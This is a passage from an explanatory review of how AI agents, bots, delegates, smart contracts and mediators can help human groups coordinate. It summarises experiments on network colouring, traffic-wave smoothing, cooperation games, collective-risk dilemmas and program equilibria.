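Agents could also write more detailed conditions. Oechssler's mechanism mainly uses conditions on the total, because people would find it unwieldy to list what they require from each other person. An agent that knew its user's friends could easily write "I will leave TikTok if ten of my fifteen closest friends leave". A computer can find the largest group whose conditions all hold by starting with everyone who pledged and repeatedly removing anyone whose condition fails, until nobody else drops out. Such pledges would suit the roughly one in five TikTok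 users who would leave without payment if they expected others to leave too.

Finally, an agent could file pledges for its user at almost no cost. In Tabarrok's example of a town where everyone had to sign, the plan failed merely because signing meant walking to the town hall. If signing costs a cent of computing time, a two-cent bonus restores the reason to sign whatever the others do. Agents would have to know their users' limits, though, since a user whose agent pledged to get the bonus may have to pay if enough others sign.

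Once people have deposited their money, a smart contract can collect it without a trusted organiser. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it pays out deposits by a rule fixed in advance. *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests combining such programs with dominant assurance contracts, so that backers need less trust in strangers. The organiser would deposit the bonus money at the start, and the program would release the pledges if enough people joined or return them with the bonus if too few did. AI agents can also write such contracts with one another.

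A smart contract controls only what is on its ledger. It can pay a builder, but someone has to check and report whether the builder has finished the dike, or whether a student has stayed off TikTok without opening a second account. Forged pledges are a similar problem, because they can trigger a drive that real people then have to pay for. Deposits help if the checks are good enough. Suppose a student would need $39 to leave along with the others, which was the average in the TikTok experiment. If the checks always catch cheats, a deposit of just over $39 will hold the student to the pledge. If they catch only half, the deposit has to be more than $78, and some students who would have kept their word may not be able to afford it.

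## Can a few programmed agents change what a human group does?

Crowdfunding drives and binding pledges need many people to sign up. Another approach, which requires no commitment from anyone, is to add a few artificial agents programmed to act in ways that help the rest of the group. These agents can be very simple. Their effect depends largely on whether the other members are stuck or free-riding, and researchers have tried them in both kinds of group.

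### A puzzle that needs mistakes

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 a puzzle. Each player held one position in a network and picked green, orange or purple. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, could change their own at any time and had five minutes. They earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank until the group succeeded (supplementary information), so nobody could gain by letting the others down.

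Groups still got stuck. Suppose four people in a row can each choose red or blue, and they have picked red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash. If the second person switches to red, she clashes with the first person instead, so she has no reason to switch, and the third person is in the same position. But if the second person switches by mistake, the first can change to blue, and the row becomes blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes left.

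In 180 of the 230 sessions, three bots replaced three people. Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds. Some always chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, while others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise followed the same rule. Depending on the session, the bots were in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or anywhere.

Of the nine combinations, only bots with 10% randomness placed in the best-connected positions made a clear difference. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 puzzles, with a median time of 103 seconds. Groups without bots solved 20 of 30, with a median of 232 seconds.

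Bots that never made mistakes reduced the number of clashes, but the remaining clashes lasted longer because the people around the bots also became less willing to experiment. Bots with 30% randomness broke up these deadlocks but created new clashes elsewhere, probably because their neighbours had less time to adjust between stray changes than at 10%. A random pick repeats the bot's current colour a third of the time, so the three bots together make a stray change about every 7.5 seconds at 10% randomness and every 2.5 seconds at 30%. Position mattered because a stray change in a well-connected spot gives several people a reason to reconsider. Even pairs of people with no link to a bot spent less time in deadlock.

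The evidence that bots helped groups find solutions faster is better than the evidence that they helped more groups find one. If the bots had no effect, a gap as large as 17 of 20 against 20 of 30 would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. With nine combinations tested, one was also fairly likely to look good by luck. But the result has some support. Among the groups without bots, those whose best-connected players made a moderate number of "wrong" choices were the most likely to succeed. In 20 further sessions, the researchers told players about the bots, and the groups were about as fast as those that hadn't been told. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* reports the same pattern among software agents playing without people, which need enough randomness to find a solution but never settle if they have too much.

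The bots helped as much as when the researchers fixed three positions in advance at colours known to fit a complete solution. Choosing those colours requires a map of the whole network, but the bots used information only about their neighbours.

### One car in a traffic jam

A jam can form on a busy road without an accident or a narrowing lane. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and so on until a driver further back has to stop. The stop then travels backwards along the line of cars.

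Whether a small disturbance grows like this depends on how densely the cars are packed. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, describe a model in which each driver aims for a speed *V*(*h*) that depends on the spacing *h* to the car ahead. The driver moves towards that speed at a rate *b*, and also tries to match the speed of the car ahead, with a strength of *a*/*h*². In a long line of such drivers, small disturbances die out if

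*V*′(*h*) < *b*/2 + *a*/*h*²

where *V*′(*h*) is how much faster a driver wants to go for each extra metre of spacing. On an open road *V*′ is close to zero, because people already drive as fast as they like. In denser traffic they pay much more attention to the gap, and beyond a critical density the condition can fail. Smooth flow is then unstable, like the middle resting point in the threshold model.

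Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. Waves formed within three minutes in all three runs. One car then held a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing only for safety. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, and when that car braked, it used up the gap instead of braking too. This left the drivers behind it with much less to react to.

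| Who set the speed of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program, with a target speed from an observer | −81% | −43% | 8.6 → 0.1 | +14% |
| A trained human driver | −50% | −22% | 9.5 → 2.3 | +10% |
| A program using only the car's own measurements | −55% | −28% | 9.7 → 2.5 | −3% |

These figures overstate the typical effect because they compare the jam with the best stretch of controlled driving. In the first run, the researchers set the car to 7.5 metres per second twice, and the variation in speed was 81% lower the first time but only 66% lower the second. The target speed also mattered. At 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could move, the wave came back.

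The stop-and-go traffic also came back when the controlled car returned to ordinary driving. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority moved groups to a new convention that could then sustain itself. The controlled car has to stay, because the smooth traffic it maintains is unstable without it. Its owner loses very little, since a car that keeps to the average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less braking.

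*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial in the same line of research, which put 100 controlled cars on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The most precise result concerns one of those cars, which used the ordinary sensors of a Toyota RAV4. Hayat and colleagues found that the variance in speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind it was half that of the traffic in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and waves reappeared about 600 metres back. The comparison covers only one car on one morning, though the other lanes showed no similar smoothing.

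Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* reports that controlled cars making up about 5% of the traffic smoothed waves and reduced fuel use for everyone. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the energy saving at 15–20% around the controlled cars. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reports that a single controlled car can affect up to 20 cars around it, which matches the 5% share, or one car in 20. Smoothing several kilometres of road therefore takes a steady supply of controlled cars rather than just one.

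Newer evidence makes it less certain that human drivers cause the waves. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) analyses a line of 25 cars in Hefei, China, in which people drove and no wave formed. Waves did form with commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. These results may be compatible with the ring experiment. On a ring, a disturbance comes round again and has more time to grow, and Stern and colleagues had told their drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. But the Hefei result is a warning about automation, since a car that closely copies the movements of the one ahead can pass on waves that a differently programmed car would absorb.

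### Choosing who meets whom

Free-riding is harder for bots to deal with. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played a 30-round game on a network. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, and paying nothing always earned more in that round. Between rounds, a few players got the chance to make or break a link.

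The researchers then added 16 bots, each linked to one person. Bots that always contributed made no meaningful difference, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last choice. Other bots always contributed and also offered their neighbour a change of links, which the neighbour could refuse.

| What the bots offered | People contributing in the first round | People contributing in the last round |
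|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A link made or broken at random | 67% | 68% |
| A new link to a contributor | 70% | 32% |
| The chance to cut a link to a free-rider | 60% | 79% |

Introducing people to contributors backfired because it also gave free-riders more people to exploit. Cutting links works better because it limits what free-riding earns. Someone who free-rides on a contributing neighbour gets 10 cents, but earns nothing more from that neighbour if the neighbour then cuts the link. Two people who contribute to each other each earn 5 cents a round, so after three rounds each has earned more than the free-rider. In these groups, contributors gradually came to earn more than free-riders.

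Sixteen bots among 16 people is a lot, even if together they had only as many links as three people, so a second experiment used a single bot with five links. The bot dropped neighbours who free-rode and looked for contributors. It offered its contributing neighbours the chance to leave any free-riders they knew, and once they had none, it introduced them to more contributors. Contributions were clearly higher than in groups without a bot. Unlike the car on the ring road, the bot became less necessary over time. By the later rounds it had drifted to the edge of the network and was mostly making introductions, the same offer that had failed when bots made it from the start.

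McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used the same basic game but had software learn its own rule. Their planner is a neural network that takes in every player's last choice and all the links between players, then recommends links to make or break. It learned by trial and error with simulated players before being used with real ones. In groups of 16 people playing 15 rounds, about 70% contributed at first. By the end, 78% contributed in groups with the planner, compared with 43% in groups whose links never changed.

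The planner nearly always recommended links between contributors and cut links between free-riders. It also treated free-riders more gently than the 2020 bots had. It offered the average free-rider 1.4 new links to contributors per round in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. Free-riders ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of them contributors. Free-riders still earned at least as much as contributors on average, so people seem to have contributed because those around them did. That may work well with people, but a player who looked only at earnings would have no reason to do the same.

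McKee and colleagues also tested a rule modelled on the 2020 bots, which first separated free-riders from contributors and then linked contributors to each other. Contributions under this rule fell to 61%, which was higher than with fixed links but well below the 79% that Shirado and Christakis had reported. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of rounds and whether bots themselves contributed. But the 79% came from only eight groups, and this partial failure to reproduce it makes that figure look too high. In both studies, changing who met whom slowed the decline.

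Such a planner also needs a position that no ordinary member has. A social media company could recommend links across its whole network, but it would have to value cooperation above goals such as the time people spend online. More recent work also gives planners control over resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to divide shared resources among neighbours on a network, then reduces its learned strategy to rules that people can read. The players are simulated and change strategy by a fixed formula, so the study can suggest rules worth testing on people but can't show that those rules work with people.

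### When agents pay, people can stop paying

Theorists study mixed populations by adding agents with fixed behaviour to a population of people who adapt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews such models and reports that a small share of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation. The benefit depends on how people adapt, for example how strongly they favour strategies that earn more.

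In a threshold game, people may adapt by leaving the work to the agents. Santos and Pacheco's model of payers and free-riders shows how. Take their groups of six that need three payers, with a 90% risk of loss and a cost of one tenth of each person's money. Now give every group one or more artificial agents that never change their behaviour. A person's payment still matters only when exactly two of the other five members pay, but some of those members are now agents. With one agent that always pays, for instance, the advantage of paying becomes

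0.9 × 4*x*(1 − *x*)³ − 0.1

where *x* is the share of people who pay, because exactly one of the other four people must pay.

| Agents in each group of six | Tipping point | People who pay in the stable mixture | Groups that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 72% | 95% |
| One that always pays | 3% | 65% | 95% |
| Two that always pay | None | 52% | 95% |
| Three that always pay | Paying dies out | 0% | 100% |
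| One that never pays | 16% | 84% | 97% |

The agents make cooperation much easier to start. With two paying agents in every group, a population in which nobody pays will start paying without any other intervention. But once people are cooperating, one or two more paying agents barely change the success rate, because people cut back by about as much as the agents add. When an agent doesn't pay, people pay more, because each payment more often decides whether the group succeeds.

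So it matters when the agents arrive. A population stuck at zero cooperation needs them, but in one that already cooperates, they mostly reduce how much people have to contribute. That reduction is worth having if the agents' contributions cost little, as when a computer program monitors a shared system, but less so if somebody has to fund them.

The calculation assumes people learn only from earnings and the agents act independently. Han and colleagues point out that real agents may belong to the same company or serve the same interest group. If one firm supplied two of the three payments each group needed, it could threaten to withdraw them all at once.

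### The penalty for being seen as a machine

People often treat a partner less generously when they think it is a machine. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* cites an earlier experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Volunteers cooperated less when the researchers told them they were playing with an artificial agent.

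In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured this penalty in groups of three, with 2,234 participants in the United States. Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but a person made every decision. Players did not know their own label, so any difference in treatment came from how the others saw them.

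In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less, £0.73 per round against £0.88. They were in the final deal slightly less often, in 84% of rounds against 88%, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals. When players labelled Human made the first offer to one opponent of each kind, they offered the opponent labelled Human 3.3 points on average and the one labelled AI 2.4. Players labelled AI made a similar distinction. The earnings gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners, and it was nearly twice as large in groups where two of the three players were labelled Human.

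Half of the design tested whether people would be kinder to an AI acting on a person's behalf. They were not measurably kinder: the gap was £0.16 for agents described as independent and £0.15 for those described as delegates. This is bad news for anyone who plans to send an agent to bargain, because the person behind the agent bears the loss. The study doesn't show whether players thought machines deserved less or expected them to accept less. Godazgar and colleagues also cite experiments in which the gap shrank or disappeared when agents behaved fairly or the group shared cooperative norms.

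The colouring bots and the bots that helped people cut links worked just as well when players knew they were bots. One likely reason is that neither kind required players to give anything up. A colouring bot doesn't compete with players for a share of money, and a player who distrusts an offer to cut a link can ignore it. The penalty for being known to be a bot therefore matters most for agents that represent someone when money is divided, and least for those that only help others coordinate.

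### Where a few agents are enough

Even among people who want the same thing, the right behaviour for an agent depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017) contrasts the colouring puzzle with a stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go for it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A mistake in the puzzle delays everyone by a few seconds, but a mistake in the hunt leaves the other person with nothing. Models in which players occasionally err predict that they will end up hunting rabbits.

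Random bots would be even more harmful in van Huyck and colleagues' effort game, where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's earnings. If three bots chose the highest effort but picked at random 10% of the time, at least one would choose a lower effort in almost a quarter of rounds. Bots that always chose the highest effort would be safer, but they couldn't raise the group's minimum above the effort of the most cautious person.

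The best uses are therefore tasks where interests agree, errors do little harm and people are stuck because each sees only a small part of the problem. One example is spacing cars on a motorway. Gächter also suggests supply chains, but warns that firms with local incentives may refuse a change that helps the whole chain. The agent's action must also count as the participation people are waiting for. A programmed car takes up as much road as any other, so the drivers behind have to respond to it. But if a student is waiting for her friends to leave TikTok, bots closing their accounts do not give her a reason to leave.

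## Do groups do better when each person sends an agent?

Unlike an added bot, an agent that acts for a particular person changes what that person contributes, so its actions count towards what the group needs. For example, a student who is waiting for her friends to leave TikTok can follow once their agents have closed the friends' accounts. Early experiments suggested that delegating to agents helps groups reach shared targets, but later results have been more mixed.

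### Choosing an agent before the first round

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues used Milinski's version of the collective-risk dilemma, with six players, a target of 120 units and a 90% risk of loss. The players, mostly students in Brussels, each took part in one of several variants.

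In one version, each player picked one of five agents, labelled only with letters, and watched it play. Three of the agents paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A "reciprocal" agent paid only if the other five players had paid at least 10 units between them in the previous round, and a "compensator" paid only if they had paid 10 or less. In another version, players programmed an agent by setting its first payment, a threshold, and its payments when the others' total in the previous round was above, at or below that threshold. In a third version, three people played directly alongside three agents copied from successful groups in the programming version.

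| Who made the payments | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents picked from the list | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents programmed by the players | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

People who delegated rarely told their agents to free-ride. Of the 48 who programmed one, 31% made it pay 2 in every round and 41% made it pay more when the others fell short. Only 8% made it pay nothing. In an earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said they had wanted to maximise the group's chance of success.

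The improvement is promising but uncertain. Combining the two all-agent versions gives 20 successes in 23 groups, but even then a gap this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The 12 human groups came from an earlier experiment, and the pandemic cut the later sessions short. Earnings also varied more when agents played. An agent that always pays 4 keeps doing so until the pool is full, however little the others give.

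In the mixed groups, players knew that three members were agents, but most could not tell which ones. They tended to blame the agents for failure. In the groups that missed the target, 80% of the people thought humans had paid more, but the agents had paid very slightly more.

### The machine or the early decision?

The proposed explanation for the higher success rate is commitment, since people who choose an agent before the first round can't change their strategy during the game. People who play directly see every payment, and may cut back out of anger or caution after a groupmate pays nothing, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. Many also wait to see what others do and try to make up the difference near the end.

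Sending an agent is a weaker commitment than a conditional pledge. Players don't see each other's instructions before choosing their own, so the instructions can't reassure anyone. They only protect a player from his or her own later reactions, and only if those reactions are not programmed into the agent. For example, if five reciprocal agents that start by contributing 2 units meet one agent that never contributes, the others' contributions total only 8 units for each of the five. This is below its threshold of 10, so all five stop after the first round with 10 units in the pool.

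*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes earlier evidence for the commitment explanation, from experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma with autonomous vehicles. People programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the researchers had expected the reverse, because earlier work with human intermediaries suggested that representatives make people more selfish. Their explanation is that selfish short-term rewards stand out less to people writing a program than to people in the middle of a game.

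That explanation doesn't require a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention another experiment by de Melo's team in which people behaved just as fairly when they simply stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, without being told that they were programming an agent. Results from the mixed groups also support the explanation. Their agents followed rules taken from successful groups, but success fell back to the human level once half of the members were people deciding round by round. If the agents' rules had been enough, these groups should have done better. However, neither this study nor its larger successor included players who wrote down a plan without an agent, so it remains unknown whether the agent matters in games with a shared target.

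The delegate's task probably matters too. In experiments on giving money away, people choose human delegates who give little, partly because they can then shift the blame. In negotiation experiments, people often program agents to be more selfish than they are themselves when they negotiate. But in threshold games, delegating to another human has also helped groups coordinate. Unlike competition over a fixed sum, a shared target gives people a reason to want a cooperative delegate.

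### Willing but imprecise

The larger test weakened the case for delegation. For *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people online and put them into 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, and groups that missed the target of 80 faced a 50% risk of losing their savings. In 71 groups the players programmed agents, and in the other 44 they paid directly. In some groups, players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, while in others they could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. After the game, the researchers announced an unexpected second one, and players with agents could reprogram them.

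In both games, people with agents paid something in more rounds than people who played directly, whether they could choose from three amounts or five. But with five amounts, only about half of the 44 groups with agents reached the target in the first game, compared with 20 of the 22 groups that played directly (91%). If delegation made no difference, a gap like that would occur about once in a thousand experiments. The second game produced a similar gap. With three amounts, success rates did not differ significantly, although the groups with agents paid 91.78 coins on average, more than the target of 80.

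The groups with agents failed mainly because their totals varied so much. Each player filled in a table that set the agent's first payment and its response to the others' average payment in the previous round. The agent could switch to a second set of responses once the pool reached a chosen amount, but the table had no entry for the number of rounds left. A person who sees 74 coins in the pool before the last round knows that the group needs six more, but no player could tell an agent to make that calculation. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, says in VUB's *How Artificial Delegates Can Help Us Act More Socially* (2025) that artificial delegates struggle with last-minute decisions by others.

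A group that aims exactly for the target will miss it about half the time if its total varies widely. To be safe, its members have to aim higher, and whether that is worth the money depends on the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 coins.

| What the group does | Chance of reaching 80 | Average earnings per player at 50% risk | Average earnings per player at 90% risk |
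|---|---|---|---|
| Pays exactly 80 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Aims for 80 but varies | 50% | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Aims for 90 but varies | 75% | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| Aims for 100 but varies | 91% | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Pays nothing | 0% | 20 | 4 |

At a 90% risk, a group with imprecise agents should aim well above the target and will still do far better than one that pays nothing. At a 50% risk, no safety margin makes up for the imprecision, and the players would earn more by paying nothing. This may be one reason delegation looked better in 2022, when the risk was 90%. The 2022 agents also stopped paying as soon as the pool was full. Terrucha and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that the 2022 groups were larger and their players could choose from only three amounts. With five amounts, a reluctant player can pay 1 instead of nothing, which may provoke the others less. The 91% success rate is also unusually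 high for direct play, since only one of Milinski's ten groups succeeded at the same risk.

The players could have written more precise programs. If all four had told their agents to pay 4 coins a round until the pool held 80 and then stop, they would have filled it in five rounds and paid 20 each. But this program is easy to exploit. If one player's agent never pays, the other three fill the pool in seven rounds and pay 28 each, while the free-rider keeps all 40. If two agents never pay, the other two players each pay all 40 of their coins. Players would need to know each other's programs before they could safely use this one.

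The best result for delegation came from the second game. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed in the first game contributed less in the second than those that had succeeded, whereas groups with agents contributed about as much after a failure as after a success. People whose agents had been in a failed group raised their contributions, even though they had just seen some groupmates pay much less than others. They may have thought the low payments were programming mistakes. They could see each other's programs between games, and most of these programs responded to what others paid, so few of the low payers had set out to free-ride. The comparison is limited because only seven of the groups that played directly had failed in the first game.

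In the three-amount version, the agents' average total fell from 91.78 to 79.85 in the second game. Terrucha and colleagues interpret this as the groups getting closer to the target, which they did on average. But with totals still varying so much between groups, the lower average also removed their safety margin.

### Mistakes before the game and during it

A year earlier, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* to argue that delegation should reduce the harm from mistakes. In the model, people who play directly can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only beforehand, when they program an agent or pick one from a list. The agent then carries out its instructions perfectly.

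Much of the case for delegating to agents is that it leaves fewer decisions that can go wrong. Suppose each decision has a 5% chance of going wrong. Six people who play directly for ten rounds make 60 decisions, and the chance that all of them are as intended is less than 5%. If each person programs an agent with four settings, the group makes 24 decisions, and the chance rises to 29%. If each person picks a ready-made agent, the group makes six decisions, and the chance is 74%. The drawback is that someone who delegates to the wrong agent by mistake is stuck with it for the whole game.

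The model also lets people copy strategies that earn more. With direct play, even rare mistakes help free-riding spread, and the success rate drops quickly. Groups that program agents succeed more often than groups that play directly when the error rate is below about 16%. For groups that pick agents, the threshold is about 45%. If people can choose whether to delegate, most eventually do when the error rate is below about 9% for programming or 38% for picking.

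The 2025 experiment suggests that the model leaves out the main advantage of direct play. The model's players never make up for their own mistakes in the next round, whereas the real players who paid directly were very good at ending up on target. The model also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in all three cases, because no experiment has measured how often they occur.

### When automation replaces the social choice

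People who program an agent for one of these games have to think about how it should treat the other players, but many kinds of automation don't require this. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied the effects of such automation in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Pairs of people drove robot vehicles by remote control in a game of chicken, in which each driver does best if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither does. Some had automatic braking, some had automatic steering, and some could send messages. The data set, *Chicken game with safety assistance* (2023), covers 150 pairs, 15 in each condition.

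According to a summary by Sony CSL, a research laboratory, automatic braking made people give way more often. Automatic steering made them put their own gain first, and they never developed the habit of giving way to each other. The effect lasted after the researchers switched the automatic steering off. Messaging helped other pairs make mutual concessions, but people with automatic steering hardly used it.

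Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic braking supports human agency, while automatic steering replaces it. A driver whose car swerves by itself no longer needs to work out with the other driver who should go first. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which more realistic surroundings led people to communicate and return favours, but automatic steering more than cancelled this benefit.

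In de Melo's experiments, by contrast, volunteers had to decide in advance whether their vehicles would cooperate. Deciding early can make people more considerate only if the decision is about other people. If an agent acts for its user's convenience without asking, the user may never have to make that decision.

### A skilled delegate that people would rather not use

In all these experiments, people wrote the rule themselves, picked a simple one or used basic driving aids. A language-model agent can also bring skill that its user lacks. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "advisor" recommended moves, a "coach" commented on moves the player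 had drafted, and a "delegate" moved for the player without asking. Players could decline the help on any turn.

Unassisted groups in an earlier study had captured about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor if they played again, while 19% would choose the delegate and 21% no help. Those who preferred the advisor often mentioned control, while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to decide.

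Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People tend to propose cautious, even swaps, while the model proposed larger trades that created more value. The delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered, but players with an advisor changed 29% of the offers it recommended, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach changed their own offers only 31% of the time after getting its comments.

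The filter probably doesn't explain all of the delegate's advantage. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help created nearly as much value as the delegate's, 3.2 units against 3.3. The difference was much larger for offers people made without help, which were worth 3.1 in delegate games and 2.7 in advisor games. Good offers from delegates may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly, or, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves in delegate games. Players in those games delegated only about half of their offers, yet their groups did slightly better than all-agent groups in simulations (about 62% against 59.5%), so some of the delegate's apparent advantage may be luck. Waiting for the model also took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left users of the advisor and coach less time to think.

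This delegate did not commit its user to anything, because the user could take over again on the next turn. If the gain is real, it came from the machine's skill at finding trades, which is useful when bargaining over chips. In the target games, the agents only carried out simple rules, so any gain came from people's own decisions. Reaching a shared target depends mostly on those decisions, along with enough precision to hit the target exactly.

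The preference for control also appeared in 2022. Most participants in both all-agent versions said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agents were less reluctant to use one again. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal earnings may explain this. A person whose agent paid too much might reasonably want to take over, even if the group succeeded. These participants preferred programming their own agents, so people may be less willing to pick a ready-made one, even though the error model predicts fewer mistakes that way.

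Worry about how others will react is another possible obstacle. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which 3,552 people trusted and cooperated less when they knew they were facing a language model, but tended to delegate to one when its use stayed hidden. Players in the chip game could not see who was using AI, so those with delegates did not risk the harsher terms that Godazgar and colleagues found for bargainers labelled as AI.

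### What personal agents on sale can do

All major AI providers now sell agents that act for their users without asking for approval at each step. Zhu and colleagues give OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode as examples. It is unclear how often people let such agents make important decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that most studies record what people intend to do or say they have done, and few observe people relying on AI.

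Such an agent could already follow a more useful instruction than the tables in the 2025 experiment allowed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of tenants who share a battery in their building. Each tenant could tell an agent to draw less power whenever the battery is likely to run out before morning. If the agents can read the battery's charge and the time, they can adjust how much they draw through the night, as the people who played directly adjusted their choices in the later rounds. This would remove much of the imprecision if the agents follow the instruction reliably.

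A personal agent would not provide the same commitment. Players in the target games could not change their agents once a game had begun, but an ordinary user can override a personal agent at any moment. A tenant who sees a neighbour charging a car at midnight can tell the agent to stop saving power. The neighbours also cannot check what instructions the agent has received. To solve both problems, the tenants would need something outside the agent, such as a building manager who collects everyone's instructions by six in the evening, publishes them and refuses changes until morning.

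To make delegation more acceptable, Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window", in which the agent announces a move and carries it out unless the user objects. This might well win over people who want to stay in control. But if the window is still open when the others' moves become visible, users can again react to a low payment by cutting their own. To preserve the commitment, the window would have to close before anyone could see the others' moves.

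## Do mediators and binding contracts make AI agents cooperate?

If users can overrule their agents at any moment, a group needs something outside the agents to hold its members to a decision. Software can provide this through mediators, contracts that move money according to what people do, and programs that read each other's code. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game that shows how these work. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each.

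### Three devices in one small game

A mediator moves for anyone who delegates to it, by a rule that everybody knows in advance. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such mediators in 2009. Suppose the rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and otherwise to defect for whoever did. Your points then depend on what the other player does:

| | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates directly |
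|---|---|---|---|
| You delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| You defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| You cooperate directly | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. It is better than defecting if both players delegate.

In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed a different device, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2 points, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1. But if one copy has an extra space in its code, both defect.

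DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The two programs' code doesn't have to be identical. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

A program can also run the other's code and copy its choice. Two such programs could simulate each other endlessly, but if each cooperates outright 5% of the time, the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this fails with three players. Each program then has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. In a group of 100, every simulation would start about 94 more, so large groups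 need a more elaborate design.

Language models can already write programs for these games, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that their programs analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it. The idea also applies to human institutions. One company can read another's bylaws, and the American compact on presidential elections resembles a program equilibrium because each state's law refers to the laws of the others. However, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) warns that even single games of this kind have counterintuitive outcomes.

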